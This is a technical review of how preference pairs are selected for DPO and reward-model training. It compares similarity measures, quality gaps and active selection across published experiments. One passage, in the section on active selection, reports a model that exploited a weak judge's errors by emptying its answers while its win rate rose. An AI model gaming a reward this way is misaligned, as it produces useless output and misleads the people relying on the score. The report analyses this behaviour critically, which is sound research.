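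Corrections were useful in SPaR. The system sampled answers, found ones that broke an instruction, and searched through successive revisions until one passed. Pairs of a failed answer and its correction had a text similarity of 0.90, compared with 0.85 for pairs of independent samples. Leaving out the corrected answers lowered the score by 2.6 points on the strictest measure in IFEval, which tests instructions that a program can check, and by 3.1 points on FollowBench, which includes more subjective instructions.

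A developer can also widen the quality gap by changing the prompt, as *Reverse Preference Optimization for Complex Instruction Following* (2025) proposes. Suppose a prompt has six requirements, and one response meets only the first three while another meets only the last three, so they are tied. Reversing the last three requirements, for instance from "use bullet points" to "do not use bullet points", means the first response meets all six and the second meets none. Because the responses are unchanged, no reviser adds its own style, but any irrelevant differences between them remain.

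### DCRM: finding pairs with a dense contrast

Huang and Goyal look for useful contrasts among existing responses instead of making new ones. Their distance-calibrated reward margin (DCRM) is

$$\text{DCRM}(y_c,y_r)=\frac{\sigma(r_c-r_r)-0.5}{e+p+1}$$

where $r_c$ and $r_r$ are a reward model's scores, $e$ is the token-level edit distance and $p$ is the absolute difference in log probability under the reference model. The numerator is 0 for a tie and approaches 0.5 as the quality gap grows. A high value means that much of the difference between two responses is a difference in quality. Shubatt and Yang's ratio of gap to dissimilarity has the same form, so if their theory holds for text, people should also find high-DCRM pairs relatively easy to label.

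For the pairs sampled from Llama 2 7B, the average reward gap was 0.0282, the average edit distance 427 and the average log-probability difference 32.5. A pair with exactly these values has a DCRM of

$$\frac{\sigma(0.0282)-0.5}{427+32.5+1}=\frac{0.00705}{460.5}\approx 0.000015$$

The published average for the dataset is about three times as high, because pairs with small distances can have very high values and pull the average up.

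The formula can also give high scores to pairs with only trivial differences. Suppose two accounts differ only in "came home safely" and "returned safely", with an edit distance of 2 and a log-probability difference of 1. If an error in the reward model creates a reward gap of just 0.001, the DCRM is 0.00006, four times that of the average pair above. In practice, sampled responses were rarely so close. Choosing the pair with the highest DCRM from five Llama 2 responses reduced the average edit distance only from 427 to 370.

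### Does DCRM predict improvement?

Huang and Goyal trained Llama 2 7B, Llama 3.2 1B and Gemma 2B on datasets made in different ways and compared each dataset's properties with the improvement on AlpacaEval:

| Property of the dataset | Correlation with improvement |
|---|---|
| DCRM | 0.59 |
| Edit distance | −0.51 |
| Log-probability difference | −0.55 |
| Reward gap | 0.43 |

DCRM accounts for 35% of the variation (the squared correlation) and the log-probability difference alone for 30%, so DCRM's advantage is modest. DCRM's correlation was 0.49 on Arena-Hard but only 0.20 on MT-Bench, a test of longer conversations.

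These correlations do not show that a higher DCRM causes better training. The datasets with the highest values mostly contained the model's own responses, which may help for other reasons. The quality of the responses matters too. For Llama 3.2 1B, pairs written by the larger Llama 3 8B had half the DCRM of the model's own pairs, but training on them led to a win rate of 27.8%, compared with 22.8% for its own.

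The re-pairing experiment is a better test, because it keeps the prompts and the pool of responses fixed and changes only which pair to use. The usual rule picks the pair with the largest reward gap, and Huang and Goyal instead picked the one with the highest DCRM. The table gives length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval, with the usual rule first:

| Source of the responses | Llama 2 7B | Llama 3.2 1B | Gemma 2B |
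|---|---|---|---|
| The model itself | 22.4% → 22.4% | 22.8% → 24.8% | 27.0% → 28.1% |
| Mistral 7B | 15.5% → 17.4% | 19.4% → 21.7% | 23.0% → 26.7% |
| One response from each of two other models | 16.2% → 16.8% | 21.7% → 24.5% | 24.4% → 26.1% |

Eight of the nine results improved by at least half a point, so taking distance into account seems to help. The effect is small for Llama 2's own responses, where the Arena-Hard score fell slightly. Huang and Goyal suggest that those responses were already so similar that there was little room to improve.

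They also removed parts of the formula when choosing among Llama 2's own responses. The win rate was 24.0% without the edit distance and 22.1% without the log-probability difference. Without the reward gap, the rule selected the closest pair, and the win rate fell to 14.8%, not far above the starting model's 12.6%. This is strong evidence against choosing close pairs by distance alone. Human labelling error cannot explain the low win rate, because a reward model provided the labels, although that model may also make more errors on near-ties.

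Another way to get pairs with similar wording but a clear difference in quality is to set a minimum quality gap first. *Beyond the Vacuum* (2026) does this in a different task, choosing strategies to make documents more visible in AI-generated search answers. Among the combinations of strategies that perform significantly worse than the chosen one, it uses the one most similar to the chosen one as the rejected example. In preference data, such a threshold would exclude most pairs like the two accounts that differ in "came home" and "returned".

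### Minimal contrasts and likelihood displacement

Likelihood displacement, in which the chosen response loses probability during training, seems to be a reason to avoid close pairs, and the CLAIR results partly support this. On CLAIR's revised pairs, DPO improved the model little, while APO-zero, which raises the chosen response's probability, improved it most. A third loss, APO-down, is designed to lower the probability of both responses, and even its best result on these pairs was worse than the starting model's. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues found that DPO behaved like APO-zero at first and like APO-down later.

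DPO and APO-zero diverge during training because they weight the two responses differently. At the start, both losses give the chosen and rejected responses equal weight. If their implicit rewards later fall to −1 and −3, DPO still gives both gradients the same weight, 0.12, so the gradients of shared tokens continue to cancel. APO-zero weights them by $\sigma(\hat r)(1-\sigma(\hat r))$, which is 0.20 for the chosen response and 0.05 for the rejected one. The gradients of shared tokens then no longer cancel, and training raises the probability of those tokens again.

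A special loss is not always necessary. Plain DPO worked well on the edited pairs of Jiang and colleagues, and Cheng and colleagues also used it. If training made the corrected answers less probable, this may have been harmless, because the probability lost by a corrected answer to an ordinary question can go mainly to other correct answers.

The pairs may also differ in their CHES score. In tests by Razin and colleagues, this score predicted displacement but edit distance did not. The CLAIR study and Jiang and colleagues' study first appeared before the score existed. Nobody seems to have calculated it for minimal-contrast pairs, or traced where the lost probability goes when DPO trains on them.

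## Experiments that train on close, distant and random pairs

Most developers have no editor that can reliably improve a response, so they have to choose pairs from the responses they already have. Zhang and colleagues tested how to choose them by training models on the closest pairs, the most distant pairs and random pairs. Other experiments use pairs selected by quality gap instead of distance, and their results seem to contradict one another.

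### Reddit comments

Zhang and colleagues used three base models from 2023: Phi-1.5 with 1.3 billion parameters, Pythia with 2.8 billion and Llama 2 with 7 billion. They first trained each model to imitate chosen responses, then used the result as the reference model for DPO. They ran DPO for one pass through each selected dataset.

SHP2, a collection of Reddit posts and comments, uses votes instead of a labeller. Training used about 11,000 posts, most with three comments and therefore three possible pairs.

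The main measure was the margin, the average difference in implicit reward between the chosen and the rejected response on test pairs:

| Pairs used for training | Phi-1.5 | Pythia 2.8B | Llama 2 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centroid rule | 1.41 | 2.54 | 3.65 |
| Most distant | 1.22 | 2.33 | 3.28 |
| Random | 1.18 | 2.23 | 3.18 |
| Closest | 0.78 | 1.88 | 2.85 |

For all three models, the most distant pairs beat random pairs by only 0.04 to 0.10, while the closest pairs fell short of random pairs by 0.33 to 0.40. The results are therefore much stronger evidence against choosing the closest pairs than for choosing the most distant ones.

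The centroid results support this reading. With three responses, the centroid rule never picks the closest pair, so its dataset mixes the most distant pairs with pairs at the middle distance. Training on this mixture worked better than training on the most distant pairs alone, so the middle pairs were probably at least as useful as the most distant ones.

A rough calculation gives the same answer. A random dataset contains about a third of each kind of pair. If its margin were the average of the three kinds' contributions, the middle pairs would contribute 3 × 1.18 − 0.78 − 1.22 = 1.54 for Phi-1.5, compared with 1.22 for the most distant pairs. An equal mixture of middle and distant pairs would then give 1.38, close to the 1.41 that the centroid rule achieved. The same calculation also puts the middle pairs ahead for Pythia and Llama 2, although it underestimates their centroid margins by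 0.13 and 0.30. Training effects don't add up this neatly, and there is only one figure for each combination, with no measure of variation between runs.

### Anthropic's dialogues

On HH-RLHF, Zhang and colleagues trained models on the close half, the distant half and a random half of the pairs. GPT-4 then compared each model's responses to 100 test prompts with those of the reference model. The win rates were as follows:

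| Task and model | Distant half | Random half | Close half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness, Phi-1.5 | 55% | 54% | 53% |
| Harmlessness, Pythia | 69% | 64% | 65% |
| Harmlessness, Llama 2 | 72% | 67% | 66% |
| Helpfulness, Phi-1.5 | 76% | 71% | 72% |
| Helpfulness, Pythia | 72% | 71% | 66% |
| Helpfulness, Llama 2 | 80% | 76% | 78% |

The win rates had standard errors between 0.042 and 0.045, so the 90% margin of error, 1.645 times the standard error, is about 0.07, or 7 percentage points. The paper gives 0.0074, apparently because of a misplaced decimal point. The distant half beat the close half by 2 to 6 percentage points, so all six differences are smaller than the margin of error of a single win rate. The margin for a difference between two win rates is larger, about 10 points if their errors are independent, although it shrinks if both models answered the same prompts.

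The six comparisons are more convincing together. The distant half came first in all six, and led the close half by an average of 4 points. The 90% margin of error on that average is about 4 points if we treat the errors as independent. The errors are not quite independent, because the three models were trained on overlapping data. Distant pairs probably had some advantage here, but its size is very uncertain.

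The close half did about as well as the random half. It was ahead in three comparisons and behind in three, with an average difference of half a point. Only the Pythia helpfulness result seems to support Zhang and colleagues' conclusion from the win rates that close pairs hurt performance. Their GPT-4 comparison on SHP2, also with 100 prompts, is mixed too. The centroid rule had the highest win rate there, but they report that the most distant pairs had the highest loss rate.

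### Larger margins without better rankings

The margins come from much larger test sets, of 1,500 to 1,900 pairs, so chance affects them less. But a margin depends on the size of the implicit rewards as well as on how often the model ranks the responses correctly. Suppose one model ranks 80% of test pairs correctly, always with a gap of 2 between the two rewards, while another ranks 70% correctly with a gap of 4. The first has a margin of 0.8 × 2 − 0.2 × 2 = 1.2, and the second has a margin of 0.7 × 4 − 0.3 × 4 = 1.6 despite being less accurate.

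Distant pairs may well have increased the scale. Zhang and colleagues observed that the implicit rewards of both the chosen and the rejected responses fell further when they trained on distant pairs. A larger scale is plausible because two distant responses share fewer tokens, so less of the training signal cancels and the model moves further from its reference. The chosen responses lost more probability in the distant pairs, which also suggests that closeness in Zhang and colleagues' embedding was not causing likelihood displacement.

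The DPO loss on test pairs is a better measure, because it penalises confident mistakes. It was also lower after training on distant pairs than on close ones. But it still depends partly on the size of the gaps. A model that ranks 70% of pairs correctly has a loss of 0.67 if its gaps are all 0.1, and 0.61 if they are all 0.85. Zhang and colleagues do not report the share of test pairs that each model ranked correctly, which would have been more informative.

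The same problem affects their claim that selecting distant pairs saves 28–65% of labelling work. The estimate is based on how soon training on the distant half reached the final margin from training on the random half, and a model can reach that margin sooner by making its implicit rewards larger. Distant pairs also produced larger margins than close pairs with two other losses, SLiC (1.48 against 0.92) and IPO (1.43 against 0.96), but these figures have the same limitation.

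### What else changed along with distance

SHP2 avoids the difference in prompts that complicates the HH-RLHF comparison, but Zhang and colleagues first removed pairs in which the higher comment score was less than 1.5 times the lower one. This excluded many of the pairs that voters had found hard to separate, where labelling error should do the most damage. Training on the closest pairs still gave the worst results, so unclear votes are unlikely to be the whole explanation. Votes can be misleading in other ways, though, for example when an early comment gets more votes because more people see it.

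SHP2 comments also come from different people, so they probably vary more than five samples from one model. The closest of three such comments may be quite unlike each other, and a developer who samples from a single model would meet much closer pairs than this experiment covered. (The experiments also say little about larger models. Zhang and colleagues mention that Meta filtered out similar samples when training Llama 3, but without publishing a detailed analysis.)

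Distance may also affect how good the chosen response is. A random pair from three comments includes the best comment two thirds of the time. If the best comment tends to be longer and more detailed than the others, the closest pair will leave it out more often than a random pair would, and the model will learn from a worse example. This would matter a great deal if DPO's results depend mainly on the quality of the chosen response.

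### The quality of the chosen response

Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, give evidence that it does. They collected five responses per prompt, mostly from other models, and ranked them by a reward model's scores. They then trained Tülu 3 8B on different combinations and averaged the results over three runs. The length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2 started from 12.7%:

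| Chosen response | Rejected response | UltraFeedback prompts | Open Assistant 2 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best | Worst | 36.5% | 20.9% |
| Best | Low | 34.5% | 19.2% |
| Best | Medium | 34.2% | 19.3% |
| Best | High | 33.6% | 19.6% |
| High | Worst | 30.9% | 17.4% |
| Medium | Worst | 26.7% | 17.0% |
| Low | Worst | 25.8% | 15.2% |

On the UltraFeedback prompts, replacing the best chosen response with a low-quality one lowered performance by 10.7 points. Replacing the worst rejected response with a high-quality one lowered it by only 2.9 points, although this made the quality gap between the two responses much smaller.

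A second experiment kept the chosen responses identical and changed only the gap between their scores and those of the rejected responses. Widening the average gap from 1.9 to 3.5 on the reward model's scale raised the win rate by 1.4 points, and widening it from 1.3 to 4.5 raised it by 0.8. Improving the chosen responses while keeping the gap roughly constant raised the win rate by 7.1 to 8.7 points.

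Pan and colleagues also explain this mathematically. Suppose that chosen responses come from a distribution $\pi_c$ and rejected ones, independently, from a distribution $\pi_r$. If a pair consists of responses $a$ and $b$, the odds that $a$ is the chosen one are

$$\frac{\pi_c(a\mid x)\,\pi_r(b\mid x)}{\pi_c(b\mid x)\,\pi_r(a\mid x)}$$

DPO fits the logarithm of these odds with the implicit reward gap. The implicit reward of a response is therefore $\log(\pi_c/\pi_r)$ plus a constant, and the model that minimises the loss is

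$$\pi(y\mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\left(\frac{\pi_c(y\mid x)}{\pi_r(y\mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

Training increases the probability of responses that are more common among the chosen than among the rejected. If the two distributions are the same, the ratio of chosen to rejected probability is 1 everywhere and the model learns nothing. Once they differ clearly, replacing bad rejected responses with terrible ones mostly changes the ratio for responses that are rare among the chosen, so it has little effect on what the model writes.

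In minimal-contrast pairs, the chosen response is an edited version of the rejected one, so the independence assumption fails and the formula does not contradict the benefits of editing. The formula also suggests that a selection rule can look good simply because the chosen responses in its pairs are better. For example, a rule that always takes the pair with the largest reward gap always includes the best response available.

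### How wide the quality gap should be

The gap mattered much more in an experiment where models learned from their own responses. In *Finding the Sweet Spot*, Xiao, Ye and colleagues (2025) sampled 200 responses to each UltraFeedback prompt from four versions of Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B, and scored them with a reward model. For each prompt, they picked seven responses: the highest-scoring, the lowest-scoring, and those nearest to the mean and to one and two standard deviations above and below it. Seven responses form 21 pairs, and they trained each of the four models separately on each kind of pair, which produced 84 trained models.

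The following table gives length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2 when the chosen response was two standard deviations above the mean. "Base" means the researchers themselves had fine-tuned the model on example conversations, and "Instruct" means they started from the developer's chat version.

| Rejected response | Llama Base | Llama Instruct | Mistral Base | Mistral Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
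| Lowest-scoring | 14.8% | 42.6% | 15.3% | 30.9% |
| Two standard deviations below the mean | 19.5% | 48.2% | 18.1% | 32.6% |
| One standard deviation below | 18.9% | 47.7% | 17.5% | 30.5% |
| At the mean | 18.6% | 47.8% | 16.7% | 26.8% |
| One standard deviation above | 15.9% | 34.6% | 11.2% | 21.9% |

The smallest gap, one standard deviation, gave poor results for every model. For the two Llama models, any gap between two and four standard deviations worked about equally well, while the Mistral models benefited more from a wide gap. Using the worst response as the rejected one was harmful in all four cases.

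This experiment controls for more than the HH-RLHF comparison. Every dataset used the same prompts, and a reward model labelled every pair, so human labelling error cannot explain why pairs with small gaps worked badly. The reward model's errors on nearly tied pairs could still have contributed.

The quality of the chosen response also mattered. With the gap fixed at two standard deviations, Llama Instruct's win rate was 38.8% when the chosen response was average and 47.8% when it was two standard deviations above average.

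Xiao and colleagues suggest that pairs with the widest score gaps cause overfitting, because training on the highest- and lowest-scoring responses produced the lowest training loss but not the best model. The lowest-scoring of 200 responses may also be broken or off-topic, like the outliers that tend to appear in the most distant pair. Training the model to reject such a response would teach it to avoid something it rarely does.

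Developers often sample five responses and pair the best with the worst. Xiao and colleagues found that increasing the number of samples from 5 to 200 gave no lasting improvement and sometimes made results worse. Their results show that this is because the gap between the two responses grows too large. If scores follow a normal distribution, the best and worst of five are on average about 2.3 standard deviations apart, which is within the useful range, while the best and worst of 200 are about 5.5 apart. Xiao and colleagues recommend taking the rejected response from five random samples and the chosen one from the whole sample. With 400 samples per prompt, this gave Llama Instruct a win rate of 49.1%, compared with 42.0% for the best and worst of all 400.

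### Pairs that a model ranks against the label

Qi, Xu and Jin (2025), in *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap*, seem to reach the opposite conclusion about small gaps. They took pairs that already had labels and calculated the implicit reward gap of each with a version of Llama 3 8B that had been through DPO. They then kept the 10% with the smallest gaps and trained other models on them. The following length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2 are for Tülu 3 8B:

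| Dataset | 10% with the smallest gaps | Random 10% | All pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHP (Reddit votes) | 17.9% | 16.6% | 17.8% |
| Skywork | 20.6% | 19.6% | 18.1% |
| UltraFeedback | 18.4% | 17.5% | 18.4% |
| RLHFlow | 19.9% | 18.6% | 18.7% |

The advantage over random selection was only 0.9 to 1.3 points, which is less than the standard error of about 1.4 points for a win rate on the benchmark's 805 questions. But the rule also improved reward models. Their accuracy on RewardBench, which tests whether a reward model gives the better of two responses a higher score, was 1.3 to 4.0 points higher than with random pairs on the same four datasets. On Anthropic's human-labelled dialogues, it was 70.5%, compared with 68.0% for random pairs.

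In Qi and colleagues' results table, their reward models beat those trained on the full datasets on 11 of 20 scores (55%), and on only one of the four overall scores. Qi and colleagues claim a higher rate, over 67.5% of cases.

However, the selected pairs are probably not near-ties. Qi and colleagues subtract the rejected response's implicit reward from the chosen one's and rank pairs by the signed difference, so a gap of −3 counts as smaller than a gap of 0.1. Their rule therefore starts with the pairs in which the selecting model scores the rejected response furthest above the chosen one. If that model scored the rejected response higher in 20–30% of pairs, as a separate reward model did in UltraFeedback and three other datasets, the lowest 10% would contain no near-ties.

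Their theoretical argument has the same flaw. They say that the DPO weight is largest when the implicit reward gap is zero, but this is true only if no gap is negative, because the weight keeps rising from 0.5 towards 1 as the gap falls below zero. They call negative gaps undesirable but still select pairs that have them.

Such pairs do the most harm if their labels are wrong, but if the labels are right, the model can learn something new from them. The results suggest most labels were good enough. But when Qi and colleagues kept only the lowest 5% of SHP, accuracy on RewardBench was 62.8%, compared with 70.6% for the lowest 10% and 71.1% for the lowest 15%. Having less data probably explains some of this drop, and the rest may be because wrong labels are more common among the most extreme pairs.

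Ru, Huang and Zhang (2026), in *RMO*, discard pairs of this kind if the starting model ranks them against the label and ranks them even more strongly against it after training on the whole dataset. They then remove some of the pairs with small gaps. Their method raised length-controlled win rates by an average of 3.4 points on models of 1 to 3 billion parameters. It also changes how pairs are grouped into batches and adds a term to the loss, so the filter accounts for only part of the improvement.

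The formula for thinning out the pairs is also a problem. If $x$ is the absolute size of the gap, the published probability of keeping a pair is

$$P(x) = \frac{1}{2}\left[1-\tanh\left(\frac{x-\tau}{\gamma}\right)\right]$$

where $\tau$ and $\gamma$ are settings. With a positive $\gamma$, this probability falls as the gap grows, so the formula would keep the near-ties and discard the clear pairs, which contradicts the description in the text. Until someone checks which version produced the results, they are weak evidence against near-ties.

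In another test, favouring easy pairs did no better than random selection for DPO training. Qi and colleagues compared their own rule with SDPO, a 2025 method by Gao and others. According to Qi and colleagues, SDPO favours pairs with a large margin and low uncertainty in the reward model. After DPO training, its win rate equalled that of random selection on SHP and was 0.5 to 2.1 points lower on the other three datasets, but it did better than random selection for training reward models. Because the test comes from the developers of a competing method, an independent comparison would be more persuasive.

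### Active selection against random selection

The rule that Oh and colleagues tested selects pairs with a large implicit reward gap before anyone labels them. It had no consistent advantage over random pairs overall, and with their better labellers it often did worse. The following win rates are averages over three runs on the harmlessness task, where the same reward model or GPT-5 mini provided the training labels and judged the results:

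| Labeller and judge | Model | Random pairs | Large-gap rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | Llama 3.2 3B | 85.5% | 78.5% |
| GPT-5 mini | Qwen3 1.7B | 85.1% | 66.4% |
| Skywork reward model | Llama 3.2 3B | 77.1% | 72.7% |
| Skywork reward model | Qwen3 1.7B | 60.9% | 61.5% |
| DeBERTa reward model | Llama 3.2 3B | 73.7% | 96.5% |
| DeBERTa reward model | Qwen3 1.7B | 97.9% | 96.7% |

The large difference for Llama with DeBERTa, which Oh and colleagues chose as a weak labeller, comes from unstable training. The runs trained on random pairs had a standard deviation of 39 points, so at least one of them must have failed badly.

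High win rates with a weak judge can also be meaningless. In one run, Gemma 2B gave shorter and shorter answers until all 16 sampled responses were empty, while its win rate according to the reward model rose from 50% to more than 70%. A model can score well by exploiting the mistakes of a judge that also provided its training labels. The GPT-5 mini results are therefore more informative than the DeBERTa ones, although GPT-5 mini also judged models trained on its own labels.

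Active selection did better on school mathematics. In *COACT*, Xu, Parmar and colleagues (2026) compared several selection rules over four rounds of training, with labels from an oracle, a labeller whose answers they treat as correct. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school problems, one model started at 23.5% accuracy. It reached 34.6% with random selection, 36.6% with an entropy-based rule and 39.4% with a rule that combined entropy and preference certainty. The combined rule sounds similar to the one Oh's team tested. The COACT method reached 43.6%, but it also trains on pairs the model labels itself, so it uses much more data.

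In the first round on MATH, a set of competition problems, random selection scored 11.4%, slightly ahead of the three standard active rules at 11.0–11.3%, while COACT scored 8.5%. The model had started at 4.6%. At that success rate, five attempts at a problem include a correct answer at most 21% of the time, so most pairs would contain two wrong answers. A rule that favours uncertain problems may then select ones that are too hard for the model, where even a perfect label teaches it little about how to solve them.

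### Which results conflict

The experiments differ in what they varied, who provided the labels and where the responses came from:

| Experiment | What varied | Who labelled | Responses from the model in training? | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues, SHP2 | Embedding distance | Reddit voters | No | Closest pairs worst, centroid rule best |
| Zhang and colleagues, HH-RLHF | Embedding distance and prompts | People | No | Distant half ahead, by uncertain amounts |
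| Pan and colleagues | Quality of each response | Reward model | Mostly not | Chosen response matters most |
| Xiao and colleagues | Reward score of each response | Reward model | Yes | Wide gaps best, except the widest |
| Qi and colleagues | Signed implicit reward gap and prompts | People, voters or AI | No | Lowest 10% better than a random 10% |
| Ru and colleagues | Filtering by gap, batches and loss | People | No | Whole method better than plain DPO |
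| Oh and colleagues | Prompt entropy and size of implicit reward gap | Reward models or GPT-5 | Yes | No consistent gain over random pairs |
| Xu and colleagues, *COACT* | Entropy and preference certainty | Oracle | Yes | Active rules ahead on GSM8K, but not at first on MATH |

Most of the apparent conflict over small gaps disappears once we separate near-ties from pairs that a model ranks against the label. Xiao's team found that near-ties worked badly, while the rule that did well for Qi's team mostly selects pairs where the model and the label disagree. Results for large gaps conflict because some gaps come from an excellent chosen response, which helps, and others from an extremely bad rejected response, which adds little and can do harm.

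A large implicit reward gap means that the model being trained already strongly favours one response. If the label matches that preference, DPO gives the pair little weight. This may be why choosing pairs with large implicit gaps did not beat random selection in the experiments by Oh's team, even though large gaps in a reward model's score were useful elsewhere.

Widening the gap added about one point in Pan's experiment but 13 points for Llama Instruct in Xiao's, and this difference is harder to explain. Pan's smallest gaps may already have been wide enough; the two teams used different reward models, so their gaps can't be compared directly. The source of the responses could also matter. A model gets most of the benefit from imitating the chosen response when a better model wrote it. If the model in training wrote both responses, it has to learn more from the contrast between them, because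 it can already produce the chosen one.

Studies still disagree over whether to train on pairs that a model ranks against the label. Qi's team selected such pairs from Anthropic's dialogues and got better reward models than with random pairs, while Ru's team discarded some of them from the same dialogues and got better language models. However, Ru's team discarded only the pairs that the model ranked even more strongly against the label after training. Those pairs may be the ones with wrong labels, in which case both teams could be right. Training the same model separately on those pairs and on the other pairs ranked against the label would test this.

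The experiments also don't show whether closeness does any harm apart from its link with small quality gaps. Small gaps were enough to produce poor results in Xiao's experiment, which used no human labels, and choosing the closest pair did badly in the DCRM study, where a reward model also provided the labels. The poor results for close pairs on SHP2 could have the same cause. Comparing close and distant SHP2 pairs with the same ratio between the two comments' vote scores would test this. If the distant pairs still trained better models, something other than the quality gap would have to explain the difference.

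## Building a preference dataset under the trade-off

Developers have to build preference datasets even though no one has yet separated the effect of similarity between responses from the effect of small quality gaps. The evidence so far supports a cautious policy of starting from roughly random pairs, removing near-copies and broken responses, and making sure that most pairs differ noticeably in quality. Published reports describe how large projects handled many of these decisions.

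### How varied the candidate responses should be

A selection rule can only choose among responses that have been generated. *Llama 2* (2023), Meta's report on its models of that year, describes taking the two responses for each comparison from two variants of the model and varying the sampling temperature, which controls how random the choice of words is. For the next generation, Meta again used two different models per prompt, which could differ in their training data, according to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes an NVIDIA dataset of about 40,000 comparisons, each between responses from two of 17 models. All three projects generated only two responses for each comparison, so the developers didn't select pairs but influenced how similar the two responses were through their choice of models.

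But different models can still write similar responses. For example, some people who write "I'm struggling with a loss" want a reply that affirms their faith, and others want a secular one. If every model gives a secular reply, the labels can't show this difference. In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) had 15,000 people in five countries choose among responses that expressed different values. They then compared these choices with the responses of 21 language models. The models' English responses matched only 41% of people's preferences. Four samples from one model included a response with traditional values for only 15% of prompts on average, and raising the temperature did not reliably help.

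The researchers then asked a single model to write four responses at once "that represent diverse values". They call this negatively correlated sampling, because including one kind of response makes a second of the same kind less likely. Coverage of traditional values rose from 15% to 60% of prompts. When they fine-tuned models to favour a particular value, pairs made this way produced win rates of about 70–90% over the starting model, while ordinary samples, even from 21 models, left the win rate close to chance. Because the same judge model labelled the pairs and evaluated the results, the experiment shows that variety made these preferences learnable, but not that users liked the trained models better.

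Meta used this method for Community Alignment, a dataset of 233,319 comparisons from 3,603 people. In the first turn of each conversation, labellers saw three deliberately varied responses and one ordinary one. Labellers will often disagree about which of two such responses is better, so many of the pairs are distant near-ties. These pairs are informative, but a single reward score can represent only an average of the preferences on each side. A developer who wants to serve both groups of labellers has to record who gave each label, as Community Alignment does.

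Variety also has a drawback when it comes from unfamiliar models. *Llama 2* warns that a reward model can quickly become less accurate when responses differ from those in its training data, so Meta collected new comparisons from its latest models before each round of tuning. A reasonable default is to sample most candidates from the model in training or its close relatives, and to add deliberately varied ones for prompts where people plausibly want different things. If other models contribute, each should supply both good and bad responses, so that a model's style alone does not predict the label.

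### Removing duplicates and broken responses

Responses should be cleaned before their similarity is calculated, because near-copies would otherwise fill the closest pairs and broken responses would fill the most distant ones. A simple program can remove duplicates that differ only in case, spacing or punctuation, as well as responses that stop mid-sentence or use the wrong language. If only one distinct response is left, the prompt has no pair to label.

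To find duplicate dialogues in Llama 3's training data, Meta grouped whole dialogues by embedding and sorted each group by a score for quality and difficulty. It then went down each sorted group, keeping a dialogue only if its cosine similarity to every dialogue already kept was below a threshold. Applied to the responses to a single prompt, this method would keep the higher-scoring of two near-copies.

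It would also delete one of two accounts of the Moon landing that differ only in the date, though that pair may be the most useful one available. Before deleting a near-copy, a developer should therefore check whether the two versions differ in a number, a name or a negation, and send the pair to a fact-checker if they do.

### Which similarity to measure

No single measure suits every purpose, so it helps to decide first what the measurement is for:

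| Purpose | Suitable measure |
|---|---|
| Finding duplicates | Wording, ignoring case and punctuation |
| Finding paraphrases | Embedding, averaged over the response after the model has read the prompt |
| Finding small but decisive changes | Edit distance, together with a list of the changed words |
| Avoiding near-ties before labelling | Gap between the scores of a reward model |
| Avoiding near-ties after labelling | The labeller's own rating of the difference |

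The last row concerns a filter that removed near-ties, however different their wording. Meta asked labellers to rate each preference as "significantly better", "better", "slightly better" or "marginally better", and trained only on pairs with one of the top two ratings. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* describes this as discarding "samples with similar responses", but the practice is not evidence for avoiding pairs with similar wording or embeddings. Meta filtered the pairs after labelling, so this saved no labelling costs.

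### Which pair to send to the labeller

After cleaning, a random pair is a sensible starting point. A developer with a reward model that performs well on the relevant prompts can do somewhat better by pairing the highest-scoring response with one that scores clearly lower, though not the lowest of a large sample. This follows from the experiments on the quality of the chosen response and the size of the gap. Without a good reward model, it is probably enough to exclude the closest pair and choose at random among the rest.

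Filtering on the quality gap can remove more prompts than expected. Haldar, Xing and Song (2026), in *Divergence based Ranked Preference Alignment for LLMs*, collected one response to each UltraFeedback prompt from each of five models of varying ability, ranked the five with a reward model and kept only rankings in which neighbouring scores were far enough apart. If each of the four gaps between neighbouring scores had a 70% chance of being large enough, independently of the others, only 24% of prompts would remain. The remaining prompts would probably also differ from the discarded ones, because factual questions produce clearer failures than requests for a poem.

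Reserving a tenth or a fifth of the labelling budget for random pairs is worthwhile, whatever rule selects the rest. Random pairs reduce efficiency only slightly, and without them there is no baseline to compare the selected pairs with later.

### What the labeller may answer

Large projects differ over whether labellers may record a tie. *Llama 2* describes requiring labellers to choose one response, with "negligibly better/unsure" as the weakest rating. Wang and colleagues offered six ratings, from "much better" to "slightly better" in each direction, and no tie. Labellers could also answer that neither response was valid, and they had to justify each choice in one or two sentences.

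Forced choices add guesses on near-ties, as the experiment with the four-legged robot showed, so an option to decline is usually worthwhile. It is better to offer several such options, because each calls for a different response:

| Answer | Next step |
|---|---|
| Both are equally good | Count it as half a label in each direction, or use both responses for imitation |
| Both are bad | Sample again, or have someone correct one of them |
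| I can't tell | Send the pair to an expert or an automatic check |

Counting a tie as half a label in each direction usefully teaches the model that the quality gap is near zero. To deal with mediocre responses, Meta let Llama 3's labellers edit the better of two responses or prompt the model to improve it, which gave a ranking of edited, chosen and rejected. The edited and chosen versions form a close pair, labelled by the person who made the correction. In CLAIR, GPT-4 makes the revisions instead.

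Strength ratings can also enter the loss. For Llama 2's reward model, Meta subtracted a margin $m$ from the difference between the two scores:

$$-\log\sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_c)-r_\phi(x,y_r)-m\big)$$

At a difference of 1, a margin of 1 raises the loss from 0.31 to 0.69, so training keeps pushing the scores apart. Meta tested a small margin of 1, 2/3, 1/3 or 0, depending on the rating, and a large one of 3, 2, 1 or 0. The following figures show the reward model's accuracy on test pairs that labellers had given each rating:

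| Margin | Significantly better | Better | Slightly better | Negligibly better or unsure | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79.1% | 66.9% | 59.8% | 54.5% | 62.5% |
| Small | 80.4% | 67.3% | 60.4% | 55.0% | 63.0% |
| Large | 80.7% | 67.5% | 60.5% | 54.3% | 62.9% |

The average gain was at most half a point, and the large margin slightly reduced accuracy on the weakest preferences. Meta dropped the margin for Llama 3 because the improvement shrank as the dataset grew. Strength ratings now seem more useful for sorting pairs than for changing the loss.

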